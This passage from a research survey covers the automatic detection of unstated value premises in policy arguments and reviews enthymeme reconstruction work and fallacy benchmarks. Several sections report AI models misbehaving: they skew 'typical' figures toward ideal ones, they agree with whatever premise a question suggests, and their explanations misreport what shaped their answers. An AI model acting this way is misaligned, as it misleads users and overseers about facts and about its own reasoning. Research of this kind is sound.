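Two of the schemes already described treat such sentences differently. The scale of advice for health news counts "Drinking wine is harmful because it causes cancer" as implicit advice, while Chen and colleagues' instructions use "GMO foods are harmful to human health" as a model example of a proposition of fact. Both choices are reasonable, because the scale measures what a text encourages readers to do and the debate scheme classifies claims by the kind of disagreement they would cause.

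A detector can record what a sentence states separately from how the text uses it, instead of choosing between the two. "Drinking wine is harmful" may be only a finding in a toxicology article, but it is probably a recommendation at the end of a column addressed to people who drink with dinner. Jo and colleagues similarly treat a claim as a role that a piece of text has in relation to other pieces, which can't be identified from the sentence alone.

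One way to find a statement's role is to add "but nobody needs to change what they do" and see whether the text still makes sense. The toxicology article still would, but the column would lose its point. The test is less useful for evaluative descriptions such as "reckless", because a text can make a value judgement without recommending a change. For example, a column could call late-night driving reckless and still consistently oppose a curfew.

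### When "typical" leans towards "ideal"

A descriptive statement can contain a hidden value judgement. Suppose a model writes, "A typical teenager watches two hours of television a day." A survey could check this, so the statement is descriptive. But the model may have picked a number closer to how much teenagers ought to watch than to how much they do watch. Any recommendation based on that number would then start from a premise biased in its favour.

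Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, tested GPT-4 for this tendency with an invented hobby called "glubbing". They showed it 100 values for the hours people spent glubbing, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10, each with a grade from A+ to D-. In one version, the prompt said that glubbing is healthy, and longer hours got better grades. In another, shorter hours did. The researchers then asked GPT-4 for the first number of glubbing hours that came to mind, and repeated each version 100 times.

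GPT-4's answers averaged 46.7 hours when more glubbing was better and 36.5 when less was better. They did not shift significantly when the numbers had no grades or random grades. When asked for the average instead, GPT-4 gave answers close to the true mean in every version. This is good evidence that values in a prompt can affect the example a model gives, even when the model can report the average correctly.

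The same researchers' evidence about real habits is much weaker. They asked GPT-4 for the average amount, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind for 36 quantities. For hours of television a day, for example, the answers averaged 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25. The first number was on the ideal side of the average in 24 of the 36 cases (p = 0.033), which the researchers took as a sign of bias towards the ideal.

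However, the first number was between 2 and 4 in 25 of the 36 cases, whatever the question. GPT-4 put the average number of calories a person eats in a day at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000, but its first numbers averaged 3.7. Most of the questions concerned things people would like less of, such as lies and parking tickets, so a small number usually lands on the ideal side. A program that answered "3" to every question would have landed on the ideal side in 26 of the 36 cases, more often than GPT-4 did.

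In a third experiment, GPT-4 rated short descriptions of, for example, high-school teachers and hospitals on how average each one was, how ideal it was, and how good an example of its category it was. In 39 of 46 cases, the last rating differed from the "average" rating in the direction of the "ideal" one. People show a similar tendency. But the last rating was partly based on asking whether the description was a "good example", wording that might itself invite a value judgement.

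In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues later extended the work to areas such as public health and economic trends. Their online summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports a lean towards the ideal across 500 concepts and 15 models, which was stronger in larger models and in those trained on human feedback. In one case study, GPT-4 acted as a doctor and tended to give patients shorter recovery times than its own average. Comparing the results for the 500 concepts with those of a program that always gives the same small number would also be useful.

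*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a rival explanation for odd samples, attributing them to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. It calls the way such a model picks a single answer "structurally degenerate", even though the model can accurately describe the full range of answers. This could explain why GPT-4 kept answering with numbers near 3, but it does not by itself explain why the glubbing answers moved up or down with the grades.

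In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) also studied the effect of training, by comparing 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned model from the same developer, trained further to give responses that people approve of. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds, such as whether to accept an offer while bargaining. The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to each possible choice, then calculated how well these probabilities correlated with what people did.

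The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The researchers argue that aligned models predict that people will behave as they should, whereas real players bluff and retaliate. The aligned models did better when players had no shared history to react to. They were more accurate in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In the single-round games, the aligned models' predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice (an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models).

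"Normative" has two meanings in this explanation. In the games with several rounds, it means fair and cooperative behaviour that people approve of. In the single-round games, it means the solution in a game theory textbook. These can conflict, as in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. Aligned models might also have done better on single-round games because they are good at textbook problems, which Shapira and colleagues partly accept. All the models were open-weight, and none of them wrote about what people typically do. The results therefore make it plausible that a chatbot's description of normal behaviour is too flattering, but they don't measure how often.

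Labelling a statement as descriptive does not show whether it is true. "A typical teenager watches two hours of television a day" is descriptive even if the number is wrong. The detector can still pick out statements about what is typical, normal or usual and send them to a fact-checker. The fact-checker should look for survey data rather than ask another aligned model, which might repeat the error.

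### Four sentences labelled by hand

This invented paragraph resembles what a model might write in favour of a curfew: "Most parents expect their teenagers home by eleven. States with a night-time driving curfew have 3 fewer serious injuries a year per 10,000 teenagers. Driving after midnight is an unnecessary danger for a new driver. A curfew is the responsible next step." It contains no modal verbs such as "should", and careful readers could disagree about whether three of its four sentences are factual, value or policy statements.

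| Sentence | Likely label | Another reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Most parents expect their teenagers home by eleven." | Descriptive, as a report of what parents demand | Value, if the text uses the parents' rule as its own standard |
| "States with a night-time driving curfew have 3 fewer serious injuries…" | Descriptive | None, though readers may disagree about whether the curfew is the cause |
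| "Driving after midnight is an unnecessary danger for a new driver." | Value, because "unnecessary" implies that the trips are not worth the risk | Descriptive, if it means only that the risk is high and most trips could take place earlier |
| "A curfew is the responsible next step." | Policy, because "next step" urges the state to act | Value, if it only praises the curfew |

The third sentence matters most. A reader who considers it descriptive will find no value premise in the paragraph and will flag a leap from facts to policy. A reader who considers it a value statement has to ask whether it is strong enough to support the conclusion. It would support advising new drivers to stay at home after midnight, but it does not justify the state making that decision for every family, so this reader could also flag the paragraph.

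However, the two readers would write different notes. One would point out that the text lacks a claim that the trips are worth less than the injuries. The other would find that claim but point out that the text lacks a justification for a legal ban. A detector could handle such sentences by keeping both labels and checking the argument once with each. It would need to mark the whole argument as contested only if the labels led to different decisions about whether to flag it.

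## Recovering the unstated value premise

Labelling the parts of the curfew argument shows that it moves from a descriptive statement to a policy statement, but not what someone would have to believe to make that move. A detector has to infer this belief, the bridge premise, from the facts and the conclusion. The premise has to do more than make the argument valid, since a one-line program could produce a premise that does that for any argument.

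### The trivial conditional

"The Moon is made of rock, so the state should impose a curfew" is a bad argument, but it becomes valid if we add the premise "If the Moon is made of rock, the state should impose a curfew." We can make any argument valid this way, because the added premise is only the claim that the conclusion is true if the original premises are. Pastor and Oostdijk, who labelled unstated premises in tweets, therefore call validity a "nearly vacuous" requirement when it is the only test of a reconstruction.

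The trivial conditional is also the weakest premise that makes an argument valid. Let P be the stated premises, C the conclusion and B any proposed bridge premise. Suppose P and B together entail C. Then in every situation where B is true, C is true if P is, which means that B entails the trivial conditional. The reverse holds as well:

P and B entail C exactly when B entails "if P, then C"

Any bridge premise strong enough for the curfew argument implies that the state should impose a curfew if it prevents 3 serious injuries a year per 10,000 teenagers. A detector that attributes only this implication to the writer can hardly be wrong, but opponents of the curfew learn nothing from it. A premise that explains the step must also apply to other cases, so it may commit the writer to more than they intended.

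| Premise added to the curfew argument | Does the conclusion follow? | What it commits the speaker to |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial: "If a curfew prevents that many injuries, the state should impose one." | Yes | Nothing beyond the argument itself |
| Weak: "Preventing serious injuries is good." | No | Counting the injuries as a reason, which most opponents of the curfew also do |
| Strong: "The state should impose any measure that prevents that many injuries." | Yes | Every equally effective restriction, however harsh |
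| Plausible: "The state should limit a group's driving when this prevents serious injuries at a modest cost to the group and no lighter measure would work as well." | Only with two further premises | Similar limits on other risky groups, perhaps including some older drivers, and no curfew if night buses would do the job |

The plausible premise is the most useful of the four, although it does not complete the argument. Someone still has to show that the burden on teenagers is modest, which is partly a value judgement, and that no lighter measure would work as well. A program that kept only premises that make the stated argument valid would discard this one and keep the trivial and strong ones.

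### Valid reconstructions that misrepresent the argument

Tests of automatic reconstruction show the same conflict. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) scored reconstructions separately for validity and for faithfulness (preserving the argument's intent without adding or distorting anything). They started from an existing system, AAR, in which a language model drafts premises and a conclusion, and a logic solver checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model tries again.

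All of AAR's reconstructions were valid, but they were often unfaithful. Ryu and colleagues had a judge model compare each one with the output of GAAR, their own improved system. Leaving out ties, AAR won only 21.4% of the comparisons. Models that simply received a prompt did much better against GAAR, even though many of their reconstructions were invalid:

| System | Valid reconstructions | Faithfulness comparisons won against GAAR |
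|---|---|---|
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to reason first | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also ran AAR and GAAR. A human expert checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with 89.2%.

AAR commonly misstated premises, often by making them too general. For example, it might turn "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" into a claim about all medicines. In a policy argument, the same mistake would turn a defensible bridge premise into a stronger one that is much easier to attack.

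GAAR avoids some of these distortions by adding a connecting premise to arguments whose premises support the conclusion without proving it: "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." This is the same trivial conditional, which is faithful because it adds nothing to what the writer said, but does not state a value. A system could therefore score perfectly on both validity and faithfulness without identifying the value premise about injuries and freedom that the curfew argument relies on.

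Ryu and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the premises in 3,175 of GAAR's reconstructions into stated and implicit ones. On average, 38% of the premises were implicit in arguments written by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, compared with 42% in *New York Times* debate columns and 52% in a 2010 handbook for debaters. The handbook's arguments were about a quarter as long as the models', which may explain much of the difference between those two groups. AI-written arguments apparently leave many premises unstated too, although these figures do not separate missing values from missing facts.

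### Reconstruction with argumentation schemes

Pastor and Oostdijk limit what an annotator may add by requiring an argumentation scheme, a common pattern of defeasible reasoning such as arguing from an expert's opinion or from an action's bad consequences. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued about sixty of them. One of Pastor and Oostdijk's examples is a tweet saying that Britain must stop the trade in people to prevent deaths on dangerous journeys, and that the government's New Plan for Immigration will target people smugglers. The tweet never asks anyone to support the plan. An annotator reconstructs the argument in four steps:

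1. Choose a scheme. This tweet fits the argument from goal: a goal is desirable and an action achieves it, so people should support the action.
2. Write the scheme's licence as a conditional: "If stopping people smugglers is desirable and the plan will stop them, we should support the plan."
3. Add the missing part, here the conclusion "We should support the New Plan for Immigration."
4. Check that the stated and added parts together entail the conclusion.

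The last step only checks that no part of the inference is missing. Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that a reconstruction can pass it and still misread the text, so they rely on the scheme and further rules to keep the content reasonable. At least two parts of the argument must be explicit, and the missing part must take a stance on the topic. A conditional that merely restates the inference does not count, so annotators cannot use one as the missing premise unless they can turn it into a real generalisation.

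When applied to the curfew argument, the method unexpectedly recovers only the weak premise. The argument again fits the argument from goal. The text includes the claims that a curfew prevents injuries and that the state should impose one, so the empty slot is the desirability of the goal. An annotator would fill it with "preventing serious injuries is desirable". The disputed assumption is now in the scheme's licence, the rule that people should support an action if it achieves a desirable goal. Taken literally, this rule is false, because an action can achieve a good goal and still have drawbacks that far outweigh it. If a detector reported only the filled slot, readers would learn only that the argument assumes injuries are bad, which they would rightly find unhelpful.

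Walton paired each scheme with critical questions that test whether its inference holds in a particular case. For an argument from a goal to an action, they include whether the action achieves the goal, whether another action would be better, what side effects it has, and whether it conflicts with other goals. The curfew argument covers at most the first question. A curfew conflicts with the goal of protecting teenagers' freedom to travel, so the writer needs a premise that preventing these injuries matters more. Going through the unanswered questions is therefore a practical way to get from the weak premise to one that opponents of the curfew would dispute.

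### How far annotators agree on what is missing

Five annotators and two validators applied the method to 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. At least three annotators labelled each tweet independently before any validator saw it. By majority vote, 66.1% of the tweets contained no enthymeme, 29.6% had a missing premise and 4.3% had a missing conclusion. The work was slow, at about 7.5 tweets an hour, and the annotators reported that the quality of their labels dropped sharply after two hours a day.

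Annotators agreed moderately on whether anything was missing. Alpha was 0.516 for the batches that three people annotated and 0.459 for the 186 tweets that all five annotated. It ranged from 0.324 to 0.759 across batches, mainly because some groups of annotators agreed with one another much more than others did.

These figures don't measure whether the annotators who found a gap filled it in the same way. One tweet accuses the authorities of using false data to recommend COVID vaccines for children and calls this an outrage. One annotator added the premise that if the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is caught doing this, it is an outrage and something must be done, which is close to the trivial conditional. Another added the much more specific premise that manipulating the data while suppressing scrutiny serves an agenda of control. A third found nothing missing. A reader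 could easily accept the first annotator's premise and reject the second's.

Some of the missing premises were factual. In one example, somebody refuses the vaccine because they want to have babies, which assumes that vaccines cause infertility. Pastor and Oostdijk searched 1,403 reconstructions for keywords. Verdicts such as "is good" or "is desirable" appeared in 12.1% of the reconstructions about immigration but only 0.4% of those about COVID-19. Phrases of collective obligation such as "we should" appeared in 11.8% and 1.1%, respectively. A keyword search misses value statements such as "vaccine mandates are wrong", so the true shares must be higher. The alpha of 0.516 measures agreement about missing premises in general, and nobody has reported a separate figure for value premises.

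### Training on disagreement

Pastor and Oostdijk also tested whether the annotators' disagreements could help a model find enthymemes. They trained two versions of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model suited to classifying text. The first learned from the majority label for each tweet, and the second from a probability estimated from all the annotators' labels. On 149 tweets that neither had seen, the second version had a macro-F1 of 0.676, compared with 0.647 for the first. It found 70.6% of the enthymemes, compared with 60.8%, a difference of about five tweets. Pastor and Oostdijk call the result preliminary, partly because the two versions also differed in how the training penalised errors.

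A follow-up study, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), found that most of the advantage of training on disagreement depended on the cut-off for calling something an enthymeme. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, training on disagreement scored 0.671 and training on majority labels 0.627. Tuning the cut-off for the majority-label model raised its score to 0.662. With cut-offs tuned for both, neither kind of training was better at any training size. Neither increasing the training data from 300 to 1,334 tweets nor adding information about how the clauses of a tweet relate to one another helped much. Every version of DeBERTa levelled off at a macro-F1 of about 0.67.

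The annotators' votes are still useful for deciding which arguments to mark as contested. Pastor and Oostdijk trained another version to predict how many of the five annotators would see an enthymeme. It was no better at predicting the majority (0.675), but it predicted the exact split of votes for 23.8% of tweets, compared with 14.6% for the version trained on vote shares. Its probabilities also matched the votes much more closely. A system like this can distinguish tweets that readers disagree about from tweets it cannot classify.

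The follow-up also shows that these models recognise clear cases where nothing is missing, but seldom give a confident answer when something is. In 81% of the tweets where at least four of the five annotators saw an enthymeme, no model gave a probability of 0.65 or more. The models seem to rely on visible signs of argument, such as a stated judgement with a reason. They do worse when a writer puts two sentences side by side and leaves readers to connect them, as in the invented example "Curfews prevent injuries. Call your senator today". Such pairs are common in persuasive writing. DeBERTa is tiny by current standards, so much larger models might do better.

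### Models that choose or write the premise

It is easier to score whether a system detects a missing premise than whether it can state that premise. In 2018, Ivan Habernal and colleagues made the harder task measurable by turning it into a choice. They published 1,970 items, each with a reason, a claim and two possible warrants, their term for the statement that connects the reason to the claim. The wrong warrant is a plausible alternative that would support the opposite claim. For the curfew, the choice might be between "injuries matter more than evenings out" and "evenings out matter more than injuries". A system can choose correctly by working out which side the writer is on, even if it couldn't produce either warrant. Pastor and Oostdijk note that the data set includes no measure of how well annotators agreed on the warrants.

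Early work on generating premises gave the model its values in advance. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, asked GPT-3.5 to explain what was wrong with acts such as crushing a frog. They supplied a fixed list of rules, one of which counts physical harm to an animal as a violation of care. GPT-3.5 had to add the linking facts, such as that a frog is an animal, and fill any gaps that a logic solver found. After three rounds, 65.1% of the explanations of easy cases were valid, compared with 22.9% when the model reasoned step by step without the solver. For hard cases, the figures were 55.2% and 10.3%. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the reliance on a fixed list is a more lasting limitation. Most people agree that hurting animals is wrong, but no agreed list contains rules for trade-offs such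 as how many lost evenings one injury is worth.

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, did not use the list. An argument graph is a diagram of which statements in a text support or attack which others. Feng and Hunter took 420 pairs of statements from a collection of short argumentative texts, split equally among supporting, attacking and unrelated pairs. For the supporting and attacking pairs, they had the model DeepSeek v3.2 write the premises connecting the two statements. A program then translated the statements and premises into logic, and a solver determined how the statements were related.

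Without added premises, the solver classified 42.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. One added premise raised this to 51.2%, and a chain of four raised it to 55.5%. These numbers do not measure how well DeepSeek recovers what a writer assumed, because Feng and Hunter told it in advance whether the first statement supported or attacked the second. DeepSeek could therefore write premises to produce that result, and it wrote none for unrelated pairs. Even with this help, the solver recognised only about half of the supporting pairs, probably in part because the program that turns sentences into formulas loses information.

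One of Feng and Hunter's examples goes from the fact that landfills produce a lot of odour to the claim that they are bad for handling our trash. When asked for one premise to link the two, DeepSeek generated "Odor is a negative environmental impact", a weak premise like "preventing injuries is good". When asked for six, it generated a chain about gases, air pollution and health that ended by calling landfills a bad solution. Feng and Hunter always discard the sixth statement because it often just repeats the claim. The other five give more reasons to dislike landfills, but none compares them with incinerators or any other way of handling trash. A longer chain can make an argument look complete without adding the comparison needed to support the conclusion.

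A system that produces several candidate premises also has to rank them. A logic solver often cannot do this alone, because two candidates may both make the argument valid, or neither may. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score. A candidate scores better if the argument supports more of the conclusion with it added, and if accepting the conclusion then causes less conflict. They also averaged the score over different guesses about which phrases in the argument imply or contradict one another.

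On five tasks, including the 2018 warrant task, averaging raised accuracy by 3 to 31 percentage points over using only the best guess. Most of this gain came from breaking ties. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, the gain shrinks to between 0.5 and 6 points. The score only compares how well two candidates fit, so a bad premise can be chosen if the other one is worse.

### The hidden duty in an argument about advertising

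*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposal for recording the reasoning of AI agents, contains the most detailed worked example of a policy argument. Chang and Chang classify the sentence "ads can be deceiving, so ads should not appear in children's programs" as an argument from negative consequences, a scheme in which an action allows some harm, people should avoid the harm, and so somebody should restrict the action. They then break the argument into five premises, of which the original sentence contains only the first.

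| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| Some ads can deceive. | Descriptive |
| Children are vulnerable to deception. | Descriptive |
| Ads in children's programmes can harm children. | Descriptive (causal) |
| Removing the ads would reduce the harm. | Descriptive (causal) |
| Protecting children from deception is worth the cost of removing the ads. | Value |

Chang and Chang judge the argument incomplete but not necessarily false. They also point out that it starts from "some ads can deceive" and ends with a ban on all ads, including harmless ones. The critical questions cover alternatives, such as labelling, parental controls and a ban on manipulative formats only, and possible drawbacks, such as less free programming for families who rely on it.

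However, the hidden warrant that Chang and Chang name is a different value premise from the one in their list. The warrant is that society has a duty to protect vulnerable children from deceptive persuasion. A broadcaster could accept this duty and still oppose the ban, because labels might fulfil it or the loss of free programmes might matter more. The duty explains why deception is a reason to act, but the ban also depends on the last premise in the list, that this reason outweighs the ban's disadvantages. A detector that stopped after finding the duty would miss this more controversial premise.

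Chang and Chang's repaired version of the argument has a similar weakness. Roughly, the argument is that if the ads predictably harm children and milder controls are not enough, then restricting or banning the ads is justified. This is much better than the original, because readers can see what evidence it needs and which alternatives it has to rule out. But the premise that protection is worth what is lost is missing again. Somebody who cares about free programming could accept every fact in the conditional and still reject the step from those facts to the policy.

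*TRACE* also includes a general procedure for finding the warrant. If the stated grounds do not support the claim, the evaluator generates the "minimal bridging proposition" and rejects the step if no plausible one exists. The logically minimal bridge is always the trivial conditional "if the grounds are true, the claim is true", so the result depends mostly on what counts as plausible. The procedure does not define "plausible", and a model applying it would have to rely on its own judgement. Chang and Chang acknowledge that such judgements are only as reliable as the model, and recommend that people check a sample of them.

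Chang and Chang present this as a design and explicitly make no claim about its performance. They worked through the advertising example themselves, so it shows what a good analysis might contain but not whether a model can produce one.

### Putting words in the speaker's mouth

Reconstructing an unstated premise can easily misrepresent the argument. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a warning from Walton and his colleagues that anyone who fills in an unstated assumption risks committing the straw man fallacy, attacking a distorted version of an opponent's argument. If a detector reports that the curfew argument assumes the state should impose any measure that prevents this many injuries, the argument's author could fairly object that she never said so and doesn't believe it.

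A careful note identifies the value premise an argument needs, without making claims about what its author believes. Readers can check a claim like "This conclusion needs a premise about when the state may restrict driving" against the text. But the text gives little evidence for a claim about the person, such as "The author thinks safety always comes before freedom."

Offering several candidate premises also helps. A note on the curfew argument could say that the recommendation might assume that injuries outweigh any loss of freedom, that they outweigh this particular loss, or that teenagers have no right to drive at night. If likely readers would dispute every candidate, the detector can flag the argument without knowing which one the author had in mind. If they would accept one and dispute another, it should mark the case as contested. The list has to include the most reasonable candidate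 the detector can find, because listing only weak ones would be unfair to the argument.

When the author is available, the simplest way to recover the premise is to ask. In *TRACE*, the evaluator tells the source what the argument seems to assume and asks, "is that your assumption?" The record then shows whether each part of the argument was stated in the text, supplied by the source in answer to a question, or reconstructed by the evaluator. Chang and Chang also calculate a "charity delta", which measures how much of the argument the evaluator had to reconstruct. A reconstructed premise improves only the evaluator's version of the argument unless the source confirms it.

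Asking works less well when a language model wrote the text. The model will nearly always give an answer, and it may agree with whatever premise the question suggests. Chang and Chang cite studies in which models' explanations misreported what had influenced their answers, so a model's "yes" is weak evidence about how it came to recommend the curfew. Asking the person who plans to publish the text or act on it is more useful. A campaign manager who has asked a model for a leaflet can decide whether the campaign is willing to state the assumption in print.

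## What fallacy benchmarks measure

Once a system has recovered a missing premise, it still has to decide whether leaving that premise out was a fault. Researchers have built many fallacy benchmarks, which are sets of labelled arguments for scoring models. Whether a high score on one of them shows that a model can catch the leap in the curfew argument depends on which faults the labels cover and whether the benchmark also contains sound arguments that the model should not flag.

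### The labels that come closest

LOGIC is a widely used benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2022. It has 2,449 examples of 13 fallacies, mostly short statements and dialogues from educational websites (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, *Beyond Logical Forms*, 2026). LOGIC has a label for appeals to popularity ("ad populum") but none for appeals to nature or tradition. In one example, a doctor refuses to stop prescribing a drug because "it has been standard practice in our department for many years". The doctor infers what people should do from what they already do, but LOGIC labels the example "irrelevant authority".

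*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) merged several earlier fallacy collections under a common set of 23 labels. These include appeals to nature, tradition and popularity, each of which can be an unsupported step from facts to values. For example, if someone argues that Thanksgiving dinner should include meat because it always has, they rely on the unstated premise that traditions are worth keeping.

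However, these labels depend on what the descriptive premise is about. The curfew argument has the same gap, but its premise is about injuries, so none of the three labels fits. A model could also learn to associate the topic with the fault. For example, "The spring is natural, so the water may contain bacteria and you should boil it" mentions nature and ends in a recommendation, but there is nothing wrong with it.

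MAFALDA's "appeal to fear" label can also fit the curfew argument too easily. Its formal template is that something terrible will happen unless we do a certain thing, so we should do it. "Without a curfew, more teenagers will be seriously injured, so the state should impose one" matches the template, but so does reasonable advice such as turning off the gas under a burning pan. The narrower informal definition requires fear to be the main justification, in place of reasoning or evidence. Under that definition, the label would not apply to a writer who calmly cites an accurate injury figure, even though the argument would still lack a value premise.

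The closest label is the "naturalistic fallacy" in FALLACIES, a collection of 232 types of fallacy from Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*. They define it as drawing a conclusion about what ought to be "based only on what is", which covers the curfew argument. Several related labels cover special cases, such as using social norms to decide what is good, or assuming that whatever the law requires is morally right. "Hypnotic bait and switch" means stating several uncontroversial truths in a row and then adding the claim the speaker wants the audience to accept, which resembles some fact-dense persuasion.

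Two other benchmarks deal only with factual conclusions. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) collects false health claims that cite real studies. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, which tests whether fallacious arguments can make a model abandon a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Closest labels | Does a label cover a sound finding followed by an unsupported policy? |
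|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | Ad populum, irrelevant authority | Only in special cases, such as a finding that a practice is popular |
| MAFALDA | Appeal to nature, appeal to tradition, ad populum | Only if the finding is that something is natural, traditional or popular |
| FALLACIES | Naturalistic fallacy | Yes, but the label also covers premises that are not research findings and conclusions that are not policies |
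| Missci | False equivalence, hasty generalization | No, because the conclusions are factual |
| LoFa | Appeal to authority | No, because the conclusions are factual |

None of the five benchmarks has a label specifically for a sound finding followed by an unsupported policy. FALLACIES does cover this step through the naturalistic fallacy, but Hong and colleagues report no separate score for that fallacy. They include it in a group of 54 types called "inappropriate presumption", along with circular reasoning and moving the goalposts. A model could therefore score well on the group while missing most naturalistic fallacies.

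### Scoring a text that has several acceptable labels

People often disagree about which fallacy a text contains. In one of MAFALDA's examples, somebody argues that their favourite candidate won the last New Hampshire primary and will therefore win the next one. A reader who thinks the two results are unrelated would call this false causality. Another reader might think that winning once helps, and call it causal oversimplification because the argument ignores other factors.

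Helwe and colleagues accept both answers. They attach a set of labels to each faulty span, a run of one or more sentences, and a system is correct if it gives any label in the set. The set can also include "no fallacy", which makes flagging the span optional. Suppose a system marks the span p with the label l, and the annotators marked the span g with the set of labels L. The match between them is:

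C = |p ∩ g| / h if l is in L, and 0 otherwise

Here |p ∩ g| is the length of the overlap and h is a length that scales the result. The system's precision depends on the best match for each span it marked, and its recall depends on the best match for each required span, ignoring optional ones. This would be a good way to score contested policy arguments, because if annotators labeled an argument both "unsupported leap" and "no fallacy", a system would not be penalized for flagging the leap or for flagging nothing.

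Helwe and colleagues annotated 200 texts this way, 63 of which contained no fallacy. They tested 13 models on all 200 and asked four people to label 20 of them. The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a text contains a fallacy, for naming its broad category (emotion, logic or credibility), and for naming the exact type.

| | Fallacy or not | Broad category | Exact type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.435 | 0.061 | 0.010 |
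| GPT-3.5, the best model | 0.627 | 0.201 | 0.138 |
| Four people, on 20 texts | 0.749 | 0.352 | 0.186 |

GPT-3.5's scores are only of historical interest, but the human scores still matter. Even with several acceptable answers, people rarely picked a span in the answer key and gave it one of the accepted labels. They agreed with each other even less. When Helwe and colleagues used one participant's answers as the key, the best average score was 0.144. A model's score for exact fallacy types therefore depends partly on whether it labels fallacies the way a particular group of annotators does. Agreement was also modest in earlier projects that Helwe and colleagues review. For example, alpha was 0.46 to 0.60 for fallacies in political debates, which is about as low as the agreement on whether a tweet leaves out a premise.

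Another problem is that Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this would make nearly every good practical argument a fallacy, including the argument that doctors should offer patients a drug because it halves deaths. Their labels are narrower, but a model given only the definition would have good reason to flag almost all advice.

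### Recognising a fault and naming it

FALLACIES includes sound arguments that closely resemble the faulty ones. For each of 232 types of fallacy, GPT-4 drafted faulty arguments and graduate students corrected the drafts until there were ten good examples. The students then changed each example as little as possible to turn it into a sound argument. In one faulty argument, a store should replace a rider's broken stirrups for free because she had a miserable ten-mile walk home in the rain after they broke. In the sound version, the store should replace them because they were under warranty.

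This pair is unusually relevant because both versions end in a "should". The warranty, unlike the walk, justifies the conclusion much as a promise does. When Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each version was correct, it answered "no" both times, correctly rejecting the faulty argument but wrongly rejecting the repaired one. A benchmark with only faulty arguments would have included just the first of these answers and counted it as a success.

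In 2023, GPT-4 judged 87.7% of the arguments correctly across all the types, compared with 50% for random guessing. When it had to name the fallacy in each faulty argument from the list of 232, it was correct only 35.0% of the time. Later researchers have concentrated on the naming task, in three different ways.

In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) turned each of the 232 definitions into a checklist of yes/no questions, with the answers that a real instance of the fallacy should produce. A model received the checklists and one faulty statement, and had to name the fallacy whose answers matched. In an extended version, the model also received a graph linking fallacies that are easy to confuse, and had to check the neighbours of each match before answering. The table shows the percentage of statements for which each model named the correct fallacy.

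| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 42.2 | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| Checklists | 55.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| Checklists and graph | 62.9 | 47.8 | 52.2 |

The checklists alone helped only Claude. The graph helped all three models, but Wang and colleagues built it from the mistakes that models had made on the same 232 statements, so the last row probably overstates how well the method would work on new statements. The models also didn't reliably go through every checklist as instructed. All the statements were faulty, with one for each type of fallacy, so the test contains only one naturalistic fallacy, and missing it would lower a model's score by less than half a percentage point.

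A checklist for the leap would also need to cover whether likely readers already accept the missing premise, which a model cannot determine from the statement alone. The same difficulty affects Papadopulos and colleagues' method of extracting recurring patterns from faulty arguments. They had Llama 3.3 70B explain the fallacies in labelled examples from LOGIC. OpenAI's o4-mini then used the examples and explanations for each label to write several patterns, keeping the connecting words and replacing the content with placeholders. Other models received these patterns in their prompts when they classified new examples.

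Six models scored between 55.8% and 62.7% on LOGIC when given only the names of the fallacies, and between 63.5% and 73.2% when also given the patterns. o4-mini had the highest score, 74.2%, when given patterns, similar examples and explanations. The patterns helped less consistently on other data. On fallacies from US presidential debates, o4-mini scored 65.5% with LOGIC's patterns and 67.3% without them.

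One pattern for ad populum is that because many people do, believe or support X, X must be "true/good/right/best/valid". It covers conclusions about both facts and values, so a model can match it correctly without noticing a step from one to the other. When asked for the five patterns that best fit the doctor's argument, o4-mini ranked this one first and a pattern for irrelevant authority second. Papadopulos and colleagues count the answer as wrong but consider it reasonable. The argument lacks a reason to think that the department's usual treatment is also the best one for its patients, and neither label identifies that gap.

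Replacing content with placeholders is especially unhelpful for detecting unsupported steps from facts to values or policies. "A curfew prevents injuries, so we should impose one" and "Boiling kills bacteria, so we should boil the water" both become "X prevents Y, so we should do X". The second argument is fine because hardly anybody objects to boiling water, but the placeholders hide which action is being proposed.

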